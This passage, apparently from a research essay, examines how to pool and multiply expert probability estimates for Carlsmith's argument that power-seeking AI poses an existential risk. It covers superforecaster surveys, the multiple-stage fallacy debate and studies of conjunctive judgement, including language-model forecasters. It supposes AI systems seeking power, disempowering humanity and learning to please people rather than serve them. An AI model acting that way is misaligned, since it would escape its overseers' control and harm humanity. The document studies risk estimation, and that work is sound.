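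That is reasonable advice, but shuffling is a poor way to get the distribution. It mixes optimists' answers with pessimists', which makes very high risks look rarer than they do in the respondents' own answers. For Aida and Bjorn, it cuts the chance of living in a world with a 94% risk from one in two to one in 64. Someone who agrees with Bates that the distribution is important therefore has a stronger reason to keep each person's answers together than someone who only wants a geometric mean.

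### Good Judgment's superforecasters

Bates's respondents came from places where many people worry about AI. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, instead asked Carlsmith's original six questions to people chosen for their forecasting record. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the work, which also covered forecasts of when AGI would arrive and whether it would lead to extinction or permanently limit humanity's potential.

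In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment labelled AI experts, answered the questions separately. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other and change their answers, and where other superforecasters added their own. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for a last round and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

| | September 2022 | May 2023 |
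|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of the medians** | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| **Median overall estimate** | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' May 2023 medians are higher than Carlsmith's 2021 figures at the first three steps and lower at the last three. The product of their first four medians is 10.4%, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. Most of the remaining difference comes from the disempowerment step, where their median was 5% and Carlsmith gave 40%. Their median probability that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe was 40%, compared with Carlsmith's 95%. Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to them on that last step, which he considered largely a question of ethics. If his figure replaced theirs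 there, the product of the medians would be 0.5%.

In September 2022 the product of the medians was three times the median overall estimate, but by May 2023 the product was about a fifth of the overall estimate.

### Which part of the gap comes from order?

The gap between the final 0.2% and 1% combines the effect of pooling order with the effect of forecasters stating totals that don't match their steps. To separate the two, we would need the median of the forecasters' own products in May 2023. The difference between 0.2% and that median would be due to order, and the difference between that median and 1% would be due to the mismatched totals. Good Judgment's public spreadsheet lists individual answers only for the first round, so the two effects can be separated only for that round.

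Twenty of the 21 gave a number for every step in that round. Their answers give the following figures.

| Pooling rule | Multiply first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Median | 0.14% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.03% | 0.28% |

(The last row uses Bates's replacement of 0% with 1% and 100% with 99%. Without it, one forecaster's 0% for disempowerment makes the pooled risk zero in either order.)

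With the arithmetic mean, two people account for four fifths of the multiply-first total. Their products are 16% and 7.8%, and the one with the higher product gave 100% for both alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. The median shows the opposite effect, because different forecasters rejected the argument at different steps. Seven of the twenty gave 1% or less for at least one step, so their products are at most 1%. But every step's median is at least 13.5%, so the product of the medians is 1.0%, higher than 17 of the twenty individual products.

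In the first round, most forecasters' overall estimates were close to the product of their step estimates. Among the 18 people who gave a usable total, the median product was 0.20% and the median stated total was 0.25%. But one forecaster stated 15% after giving steps that multiply to 0.4%, and another stated 5% after giving steps that multiply to 0.007%.

So in the first round, taking medians before multiplying raised the product well above the typical forecaster's total. If the order had the same effect in May 2023, it can't explain why the product was too low that time, and the stated totals must have been at least five times the typical product. Estimating the total directly would then account for more than the whole shortfall. This is only an inference from the earlier answers, and it may not hold for May 2023 because the median can favour either order, the discussion changed many opinions,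 and new people joined. The final medians also used each person's latest forecast, so anyone who revised a step without revising the total could have widened the gap.

The superforecasters' answers to the extra questions imply a higher risk than their answers for the six steps. Their median estimates were 40% for AGI by 2070 and, if AGI exists by then, 6% for extinction or a drastic loss of potential by 2200 through loss of control of AGI. Multiplying these two medians, which is also pooling first, gives 2.4%, over ten times the product of the six medians. The comparison is loose because the extra questions allow 130 more years for the catastrophe and define the technology differently.

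### Newer elicitations

More recent projects have collected estimates of the overall probability or of some steps in the chain, but those described here have not published each respondent's answers to the individual steps, which are needed to compare the two orders.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the path to an AI catastrophe into four probabilities. A version that quotes forecasts from March 2026 reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet asked experts for these four numbers, and it uses illustrative values instead. One scenario uses 50%, 1%, 1% and 1% and appears beside the AI researcher Yann LeCun's overall estimate of below 0.01%. Because LeCun didn't provide these four values, they can't show whether his own answers would rise and fall with other people's.

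*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts about separate parts of a risk model. For each parameter and each level of AI capability, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts follow a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which is meant to reduce overconfidence. An analyst who combines the experts' answers for each parameter and then runs the model has pooled first. Multiplying first would require running the model once for each expert and then pooling the outputs, which is possible only if the same experts answer for every parameter.

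Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a tree of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, built in the 2026 round of the training programme AI Safety Camp. Readers can set their own probability for each pathway and see how much their total depends on each assumption. This keeps each person's answers together, which is necessary for multiplying before pooling. Collecting such trees from many readers would allow the same comparison as the reviewers' answers to Carlsmith.

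The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives some indirect evidence about how people's answers to different steps are correlated. It brought together people who were concerned about AI and people who were sceptical, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by roughly 20 percentage points, and one of the best short-term cruxes was expected to close only about one of those points. That fits the critics' view that people disagree about AI risk as a whole rather than about one step, although the study didn't measure correlations between steps.

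*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that descriptions of possible catastrophes have become more sophisticated, while methods for assigning probabilities to them remain limited. It discusses event trees, which engineers use to follow an accident through successive failures and put a probability on each branch. Carlsmith's chain is a simple event tree in which only one path leads to catastrophe, so an analyst who fills in such a tree with several experts' answers also has to choose whether to multiply or pool first.

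## Does multiplying many steps make the risk look too low?

Multiplying many steps can make the risk look too low if the people estimating the steps make certain errors. They may take too little account of the earlier steps, avoid probabilities near 100%, or leave out other routes to the same outcome. Yudkowsky calls these errors the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplication itself doesn't cause them, and there is little evidence on how often forecasters make them. Changing the order of pooling can't correct estimates that were already too low, but pooling first with fixed weights can add an error of the same kind, even when every expert has answered perfectly.

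### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky set out the objection in March 2016, in a Facebook post about Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. The previous August, the forecaster Nate Silver had given Trump a 2% chance of winning it. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures for the last two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but the chance implied by prediction markets was 74%.

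Trump won the nomination that July. His win is little evidence about whether 2% was too low, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky allowed that a low figure might have been reasonable in 2015. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, because it suggests that 50% was too low for each of the last two stages once Trump had passed the first four. Traders in March 2016 also knew much else about the race, though, so Silver's mistake may not explain the whole gap. Using 74% instead of 25% for the last two stages combined would have raised the total only from 1.6% to 4.6%. If the right figure was much higher than that, the estimates for the first four stages must have been too low as well.

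Yudkowsky traced the problem to these errors:

- People give a later step the probability it seems to have today, instead of the one it would have if all the earlier steps had happened. Even people who try to condition on the earlier steps tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.
- People prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, so adding steps can push the total for almost anything towards zero. Somebody who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more steps.
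- The outcome may have other routes to it, so that not every listed step has to happen.

All of this is consistent with the chain rule, which is an identity. If the conditional probabilities are right, the product is right, however many steps there are. Splitting a step in two doesn't change the product, as long as the answers stay consistent. For example, a step with a 60% chance might become two steps with chances of 75% and 80%, which multiply to 60%. So if the product is too low, either some of the inputs must be too low or someone must be reading the product as the probability of something broader than "all these steps happen".

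### Updating on the earlier steps

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Somebody draws a coin at random and tosses it six times. The first toss has a 75% chance of heads. Each head makes it more likely that the coin is the two-headed one, so the chances of heads on the six tosses, each assuming all earlier tosses were heads, are 75%, 83%, 90%, 94%, 97% and 98%. Their product, the chance of six heads, is 51%. Somebody who used 75% for every toss would get 18%, about a third of the right answer.

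In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares argued that if the first one or two steps that somebody named in advance come true, some underlying cause is probably at work, and it will tend to make the later steps happen too. Carlsmith agreed in his replies. His candidates for such a cause were a fast and concentrated jump in AI abilities, the general incompetence of civilisation, and Yudkowsky being right about AI in general. But he saw little connection in the world itself between how hard alignment is and when the technology arrives. He thought any correlation between steps like those would come mainly from learning whose picture of AI is right.

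Carlsmith's remedy was to make the underlying cause a step of its own. In Trump's case, one would estimate how likely it was that he was a really effective campaigner, and also count the cases where he won without being one. The same method works for the coins. There is a 50% chance of drawing the two-headed coin, which is certain to give six heads, and a 50% chance of drawing the fair one, which has a 1 in 64 chance of doing so. Weighting the two cases by these chances and adding them gives 51%, with no need to update between tosses.

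Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that a person frozen after death could one day be revived. He said it ignored both conditioning and alternative routes. Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that all his probabilities were conditional on nothing earlier having gone wrong, as a footnote to the original estimate had explained. He had also adjusted for what the earlier steps implied. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating a revived person would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would very probably have cheap and powerful computers. He conceded that nobody can fully imagine having seen several surprises, and took this as a reason to trust such estimates less.

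A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that if the freezing and storage went well, nine of the ten later things that could go wrong would become less likely. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance of the freezing and storage going well. If they did, one explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make somebody more likely to develop the technology for revival. The commenter gave no new figures and doubted that anyone could condition properly on each of about thirty events.

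Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, signing up and paying, by estimating each step and multiplying. Kaufman said this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Both examples are evidence that multiplying steps can work. However, a business can measure how many visitors sign up and correct its estimate the next month, and tournament forecasters soon learn how their questions turned out. Carlsmith's reviewers had no such feedback on disempowerment.

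### Avoiding probabilities near 100%

Small differences between high probabilities grow quickly over six steps.

| Probability given to each of six steps | Product |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 94% |

An expert who thinks a catastrophe is 50% likely must give the six steps an average probability of about 89%, and one who thinks it is 90% likely must average about 98%. Many careful people would hesitate to write down 98% six times in a row, especially if they have read that events people call 90% likely usually happen less often than that. Yet prediction markets in March 2016 implied probabilities of roughly 90% and 80% for Trump's last two stages, and Yudkowsky pointed out that these would have sounded overconfident without a market behind them.

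One commenter on the post was much more worried about people being overconfident because of badly thought-out models. Another replied that the fallacy also leads to overconfidence, since it makes people give events extremely low probabilities. The two concerns are compatible, because six cautious answers of 50% multiply to about 1.6%, which implies near-certainty that the chain will fail.

Soares applied this argument to Carlsmith's 5%. He wrote that if people try to look reasonably uncertain at each of n steps, the product tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for the six-step version of Carlsmith's argument and 12.5% for the three-step version in his appendix. Soares found it suspicious that 5% lies between these figures and close to their geometric mean, and worried that most of the result came from the format.

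The available figures only weakly support this. Carlsmith's three-step version also came to about 5%. If a habit of answering near 50% had determined his total, halving the number of steps should have raised it about eightfold. Soares ran a similar test on himself. His answers to the three-step version had multiplied to 77%. Going through the six steps quickly, he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he, too, had failed to correct fully for the fallacy, but a fall of about a tenth is much smaller than an eightfold one. Both tests are imperfect because the two men knew their earlier totals and could have chosen steps to match, even without meaning to.

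The format doesn't lead everyone to similar totals either. The ten complete sets of answers to Carlsmith's steps gave totals from 0.00002% to 43.5%. A reluctance to use extreme numbers can also make a total too high. If the right answer for a step is 0.1%, as Thorstad thought it was for alignment difficulty, a reviewer who is reluctant to go below 10% will overstate the total a hundredfold. The bias lowers the product only where the right answers are mostly above the middle of the scale, and Carlsmith and his critics disagree about whether they are.

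Carlsmith defended the length of his argument by distinguishing arguments that really need many things to happen from arguments that have been split into unnecessary steps. His example of the first kind was a prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be hit by lightning while a shark eats you. For AI, he thought at least three claims were separate: that the technology arrives by 2070, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it and all die. Reasonable people can be unsure of each for different reasons. On a later step, Soares considered it hard for an AI system to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith conceded that he had been thinking about changing his disempowerment figure to reflect a stronger link between the two.

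### Other routes to the outcome

If a catastrophe can happen without all the listed steps, the product is a lower bound. How far below the true risk it lies depends on what share of catastrophes would pass through every step:

risk of catastrophe = product of the steps / P(all the steps happen given a catastrophe)

If half of all catastrophes would follow the chain, the true risk is twice the product. Missing routes alone could explain the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% only if about 7% of catastrophes would follow the chain.

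Carlsmith told Soares that scenarios outside his six steps did not feel close to half of the total risk, because basically any story in which power-seeking AI destroys humanity's future includes great damage and disempowerment. Besides the cases of weak incentives that he had already allowed for, the main exception he saw was that alignment might be easy but people might fail anyway. Soares put more weight on developers accidentally releasing a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy.

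Kaufman gave the same kind of answer about cryonics. The main alternative to scanning a frozen brain and simulating it is reviving the body, and he gave that less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect tissue during freezing are so toxic. Even if his figure is wrong, naming the other route and estimating its probability is the way to answer the objection, because the possibility of other routes doesn't by itself show that a total is much too low.

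### Long lists of routes make the risk look too high

Errors can also make the risk look too high. Kaufman gave the example of somebody who puts the chance of war at 50% but, when asked about each country separately, gives 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. Unless the two wars would always happen together, the separate answers imply that the chance of at least one war is more than 50%. If the wars were independent, it would be 75%.

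An argument that lists many ways for AI to cause a disaster can inflate the risk in this way. Suppose it names six routes and a reader gives each one a 5% chance, assuming the others haven't already happened. The total risk is then 26%. At 20% each, it is 74%. The calculation is the same as for six required steps, except that it gives the chance of avoiding disaster, which requires avoiding all six routes. If a reader treats 5% as the lowest reasonable answer, any long enough list will produce a high total.

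Soares used the same symmetry against Carlsmith. In an appendix, Carlsmith had also phrased the argument in terms of how things could go well, and Soares noted that this didn't answer his criticism. Survival still needed only one step to go right, so moderate answers would still favour it. With six steps at 50% each, the chance of survival is 63 in 64. Carlsmith replied that he had written the positive version for a different reason, to counter people's habit of treating low probabilities as the properly sceptical choice.

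Soares sketched an alternative argument in which survival depends on several conditions. Humanity would need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that handles alignment seriously and competently. Somebody trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, leaving a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not offer these as his own numbers. Carlsmith found the example helpful but objected that humanity might survive without all three, for instance if the alignment problem turned out to be easy enough for a less competent field to solve. This is the missing-routes objection applied to survival. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, its total chance of survival would be about 46%.

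Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He wrote that Carlsmith asks whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, when he should ask whether humanity reaches a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland thought this framing might bias Carlsmith, the reviewers and readers towards low estimates. Someone who starts from Lifland's question has to explain how things go well, and that explanation may itself need many steps.

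The practical test is to write both chains, one for catastrophe and one for survival, and see whether their totals add up to about 100%. If someone gets 5% for the first and 22.5% for the second, at least one total is badly wrong, and they have to decide which estimates to change. Carlsmith wanted to work out a survival chain he could endorse, but was unsure what it would mean to put a probability on "you need all three of these things".

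### Correlations between the reviewers' answers

If the same underlying causes affect several steps, people who are pessimistic about one step should tend to be pessimistic about the others. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a forum post by AronT, checked this using the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers. It converted each answer to log odds and calculated the correlation between every pair of steps. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. If each were independently as likely to be positive as negative, the chance of two or fewer negative ones would be 0.4%.

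AronT immediately warned readers to put almost no trust in the 0.4% figure. The 15 correlations come from the same few people, so they are not independent and the calculation behind the figure doesn't apply. A low probability of seeing the data if there is no effect also doesn't mean a low probability that there is no effect. AronT also asked whether the post would have included the result if it had pointed the other way.

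The number of positive correlations also depends heavily on one reviewer. Soares had answered only three steps, so AronT divided his second answer equally between two of Carlsmith's steps and his third between the remaining three. That gave Soares very high probabilities at all five, which raises the correlations between them. Among the ten people who answered every step themselves, only 10 of the 15 correlations are positive. Adding Soares, with his answers divided this way, brings the count to 14, one of them barely above zero. Removing Thorstad from the ten, instead of adding Soares, gives 12.

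Even if all 15 correlations were positive, they would show only that some reviewers are generally more worried than others. That could be true even if every reviewer had conditioned perfectly, so it wouldn't show that anyone had committed the fallacy. To find out whether a particular reviewer's estimates for later steps are too low, one would have to know how that reviewer would change them if the earlier steps came true.

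AronT's argument about disagreement is more persuasive than the one about correlations. People usually estimate a risk like this because somebody else thinks it is high. If several steps then happen that an optimist thought unlikely, the optimist has learned that the pessimist's way of thinking leads to better predictions, even if the optimist doesn't understand it. AronT compared this to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. Even if the reasons for each trade were unrelated, the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing on Thursday. Similarly, somebody who doubted the first four steps in a chain about AI and then saw them happen should move towards the pessimists on the fifth, even if their own reasons for doubting it haven't changed.

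The post supports this with a theorem about logical inductors, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve over time. Suppose an efficient procedure produces an endless series of statements consistent with what the reasoner takes as given. The reasoner's probability for the next statement, assuming all the earlier ones are true, then approaches 100% as the series grows. This formalises learning to trust a source, but it describes only what happens in the limit. Carlsmith's chain has six steps, so the theorem doesn't determine how much an expert should raise the probability of the sixth.

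AronT was 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct, and believed that multiplying steps gives systematically low answers. According to the post, people often say experience has shown this, but AronT had not found good evidence for it.

### The superforecasters' totals

Good Judgment added a question about the fallacy when it surveyed superforecasters on Carlsmith's argument. It asked whether the product of the forecasters' step probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and if so, in which direction. The public spreadsheet lists most forecasters' overall probabilities beside their step probabilities, but it has no column for replies to this question.

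Allowing for rounding, 13 of the 18 usable totals from the first round match the product of the forecaster's steps. One total is lower than the product, at 12% against 16%, and four are higher. Among those four, the smallest mismatch is a total of 5% against a product of 2.8%, and two are the large mismatches described earlier. The fourth is harder to interpret because the forecaster answered twice, using two definitions of one term, and Carlsmith averaged the answers.

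The direction of the mismatches fits the objection, but there are only five. The 13 matches are weak evidence against it, because a forecaster who calculated the total by multiplying would match automatically, whatever their direct estimate would have been. Kokotajlo's mismatch is clearer evidence, since he blamed the fallacy for part of it.

### A dispute over five steps

The objection is still in use. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and estimated the risk of extinction from misaligned AI with five steps. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied about ten years after Yudkowsky had named the fallacy, and accused him of all three errors. Bentham's Bulldog mostly gave the chance that things go well at each step. Turned into steps towards catastrophe,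 his figures are:

| Step, if the earlier steps have happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training does not make them safe | 30% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods fail as well | 30% |
| People do not shut the AI down after near-misses | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |
| **Product** | **2.6%** |

The arithmetic is right. Bentham's Bulldog called a risk of this size insane and urged readers to consider working on alignment. He also denied committing the fallacy, saying that he had explicitly conditioned each step on the earlier ones. He contrasted his case with Silver's, where a candidate who had passed the first three stages would very likely pass the rest. With AI, he thought alignment would still be reasonably likely even if ordinary training failed to produce it.

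Harms accepted that reasoning in steps is sometimes good, but replied that saying you are conditioning doesn't prove that you have done it. He objected especially to a remark that "the outside view" leaves considerable uncertainty about many of the steps. A later step is about one particular world, in which several safeguards have already failed. He thought general modesty about controversial claims was a poor guide to that world and pulled the answers towards the middle. To show the effect, he split humanity's survival over the next hundred years into a hundred yearly steps. Giving each a 99% chance seems modest, but implies a 63% chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone. His example also shows the reverse error, since its long chain makes the disaster look likely.

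Incomplete conditioning seems most plausible at the third step. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than it looked, so more sophisticated methods should be more likely to fail too. Bentham's Bulldog nevertheless gave both kinds of failure the same 30%. Raising the third step from 30% to 60% would double the total to 5.2%, and also raising the fourth from 40% to 60% would bring it to 7.8%. But the fourth step's probability could instead be lower than 40%, since obviously misaligned AI systems would give people more warnings to act on.

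Correcting the last three steps can't raise the total above 27%, the product of the first two. Most of the difference between Bentham's Bulldog's estimate and the book's therefore comes from the second step, whether ordinary training will make superintelligent AI safe. Harms argued that it won't, because training on human approval teaches an AI to please people, and what pleases people isn't always good for them. This disagreement is about AI, so a rule for multiplying probabilities can't settle it.

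Harms listed three routes to disaster that the chain leaves out: deliberate misuse, a single rogue system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of human power to AI. Bentham's Bulldog had put the risk from misuse at 8%, but separately from the chain. His 2.6% is a fair estimate of the risk from misalignment, which is how he described it. Quoting it as his total risk of disaster from AI leaves out misuse, which he considered about three times as likely.

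### Why changing the order does not remove the error

Suppose every expert's answer to each of six steps is a tenth lower than it should be. Each expert's product is then 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%, of the right figure. With the arithmetic mean, the median or the geometric mean of probabilities, the group figure is also 53% of what it should be, whether the analyst multiplies or pools first, because lowering every answer to a step by the same proportion lowers the pooled answer by that proportion. The ratio between the results of the two orders stays the same, so comparing them can't reveal the error, and switching orders can't correct it. The geometric mean of odds doesn't fall by exactly the same proportion as the answers, but it also falls in both orders.

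However, pooling first with fixed weights can make a group fail to condition on earlier steps even when every member conditions correctly. Suppose one expert is sure that the coin from the bag is fair and gives each toss a 50% chance of heads, while another is sure that it has two heads and gives each toss 100%. Neither has reason to change their estimate after earlier tosses, and each expert's product is correct for the coin they believe in. For six heads in a row, averaging the products gives 51%, while averaging the answers to each toss gives 75% every time and a product of 18%. After five heads, the fixed weights still count the expert who believes the coin is fair as heavily as at the start. The linear pool avoids this by shifting weight towards the expert who expected the heads.

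The pooling rule determines whether fixed weights lower the group figure. With the geometric mean of odds, pooling first never gives a lower figure than multiplying first, so a critic can't assume a pool-first estimate is too low without knowing which rule produced it.

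## Do step estimates multiply to what people say directly?

Step estimates often don't multiply to the figure people give directly. When people directly estimate the chance that several events will all happen, they tend to go well above the product of the individual probabilities. In experiments with known probabilities, the product is much closer to the truth. In forecasts of real events, where people can also be wrong about the steps, multiplying has shown no clear advantage over estimating directly.

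### Judging three spinners at once

In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of simpler events. Their choices showed that people judge the probability of a compound event to be closer to the probability of its parts than it really is. They overestimate the chance that every event in a series happens and underestimate the chance that at least one does. If the same habit affects judgements about AI, a direct estimate of a catastrophe that requires six steps will be too high, and a lower figure from multiplying the step estimates may be a correction rather than a case of the multiple-stage fallacy.

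Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, measured the size of the error. He showed people sets of three spinners, each a disc with an arrow and a black sector, and asked for the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black. The same people later judged single spinners. The table gives the results from a group of 60 people for sets with three equal sectors. The last column is the product of the group's mean answers for single spinners, so it is a pool-first figure.

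| Chance of black on each spinner | True chance of three blacks | Mean direct answer | Product of mean single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.2% | 8.0% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 31.3% | 11.4% |

The direct answers were about 40 times too high for the rarest event and two and a half times too high for the most likely one. The averages were similar across all 204 people who gave complete answers, some of whom saw written percentages instead of spinners. Earlier experiments that Fischhoff cites also found overestimates. For the chance of three 25% events all happening, Bar-Hillel's participants gave about 15% and those of Cohen, Chesnick and Haran gave 11%.

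Part of this comes from averaging. If the right answer is 0.2%, a careless answer can be far too high but only slightly too low, so careless people raise the mean. Many participants were careless, or didn't know the rule that the chance of several events all happening can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. Only 47 of 210 people kept to the rule for all twelve sets, and the full group broke it about 40% of the time. Among the people who broke it at most twice, the mean answers were 1.5%, 3.9% and 14.9%. Their mean for the rarest event was still about seven times too high, but their mean for the 12.5% event was nearly right. Experts on AI presumably resemble this group more than the full sample, so the bias may matter a lot for a risk below 1% and not much for a risk above 10%.

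The answers changed little when Fischhoff gave 115 other people a realistic story, in which the three spinners stood for a landfill leaking, the chemicals reaching somebody, and that person falling ill. Their average answers for the three levels of risk were 7.7%, 14.1% and 29.7%. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) tested repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links between them. People seemed to reason differently in different situations, but they overestimated the probability of the compound event in all of them. In the first experiment of *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), more experience with the single events made people better at telling likelier combinations from less likely ones, but their estimates stayed too high.

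The bias reverses if a catastrophe needs only one of several things to happen. After judging twelve single spinners, Fischhoff's participants gave a 67% chance that at least one would stop in the black, but their answers for the single spinners implied 99.6%. So a direct estimate can also be too low if the catastrophe could happen in many separate ways and the person is thinking about all of them.

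Fischhoff also reversed the task, asking people to draw three sectors that would together give a chosen chance of winning. When the target was 12.5%, the sectors they drew gave an average chance of 2.6%. Multiplying the average sector sizes instead gives 1.0%, so the arithmetic mean is again higher when multiplying comes first. Both figures are far below the target because people underestimated how quickly three moderate chances multiply to a small one.

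### Forecasting real events

People can see the probability on a spinner, so multiplying only has to correct their arithmetic. In a real forecast, they can also misjudge the steps. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) collected 36 people's forecasts of real events, including single events, events conditional on others, and compound events. They then calculated each compound probability from the person's single and conditional answers and compared the result with the person's direct estimate.

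The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, so events given a 70% chance, for example, came no closer to happening 70% of the time. They were also no better at separating events that happened from those that didn't. The direct compound forecasts did about as well as the forecasts of single events, which is hard to reconcile with the large errors on spinners. With 36 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit from multiplying, but it should have detected one as large as the benefit in the table.

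Wright, Bolger and Rowe review such work in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (2009). They point out that calculating the total guarantees that the answers are consistent but not that they are correct, and that it magnifies any systematic error in the parts. They also suggest that the experimenters' way of splitting a problem may not match how the forecasters think about it, and recommend letting people split it the way they prefer. Carlsmith's reviewers instead had to give estimates for steps that he had chosen.

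### When splitting reduces random error

Even an unbiased person will give slightly different answers on different days. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) models how random errors in the parts of an estimate carry over to the total, and compares the result with the random error of a direct estimate. Splitting an estimate into parts reduces random error only if the estimates of the parts are reliable enough.

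For a chain, the condition follows from the algebra of independent errors. Suppose that the answers to each of n steps are right on average and have a standard deviation equal to a fraction c of the true value. The product is then also right on average, and its standard deviation, as a fraction of the true product, is

√((1 + c²)ⁿ − 1)

With six steps and a c of 20%, this comes to 52%. Splitting reduces random error only if direct estimates of the same event vary by more than about half of its true probability. For a true risk of 5%, that means a standard deviation above 2.6 percentage points. People could easily vary that much when they judge an unfamiliar event, so splitting may well help. But the formula holds only if the errors at different steps are unrelated, and an expert's mood may push all six answers the same way.

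There is better evidence for a different kind of split. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. For some answers, the students estimated how likely a statement was if a related event was true and if it was not, and the researchers combined the estimates. The factory manager's overall 16% chance of running out of parts, which covers both the port closing and the port staying open, came from this kind of calculation. The combined answers were more accurate than direct ones, and more stable when the students took the questionnaire again.

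This method takes a weighted average over cases, so errors can cancel. If two cases are equally likely and the estimate for each is off by about 10 percentage points in unrelated ways, the average is off by only about 7. A chain doesn't average its steps, because they lie on a single path. The students' success therefore supports adding a hidden cause as a separate case, as Carlsmith suggested, more than it supports multiplying six steps.

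Research on multiplying estimates has mostly dealt with quantities. For example, one can estimate a country's yearly tyre sales by multiplying the number of cars by the number of tyres each car needs in a year. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected such splits to help only when the answer was both extreme and very uncertain. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found an improvement on nine problems of this kind, but none on six others. They then gave ten new problems to 280 people, who made 1,078 estimates. Splitting again improved accuracy for extreme and uncertain quantities, but often reduced it for the rest.

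The probability of an AI catastrophe is uncertain, but the experts disagree about whether it is extreme. Thorstad's total is small enough to count as extreme, but Kokotajlo's is not. Also, unlike a probability, a factor in estimating a quantity can be larger than one, so adding factors doesn't automatically lower the result.

### Language models

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of compound questions separately, so that it can't adjust one answer to fit another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's probability for A, times its probability for B given A, times its probability for C given both, equalled its direct probability for all three. OpenAI's o1-mini failed 30% of these checks on questions from forecasting sites and 54% on questions generated from news articles. A check counted as failed only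 if the inconsistency was at least as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

That model is now two years old, and newer ones make fewer elementary mistakes. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five recent models gave a combination of events a higher probability than one of its parts on between 0% and 10% of 50 items. Avoiding this error doesn't make a direct estimate accurate, though, as Fischhoff's more careful participants showed. Models also still have some trouble with combinations. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), adding questions about the joint outcomes of two stocks made the models' forecasts less consistent, enough to earn somebody betting against them about an extra quarter of a cent per dollar.

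*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven current models 1,590 prompts each and compared their direct answers with split ones on problems whose exact answers were known. For example, a model might have to judge whether a report was true when the reliability of its source was uncertain. As in the students' experiments, the split was a weighted average over cases, although some of the events combined several claims. For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and split answers differed by less than two percentage points on average.

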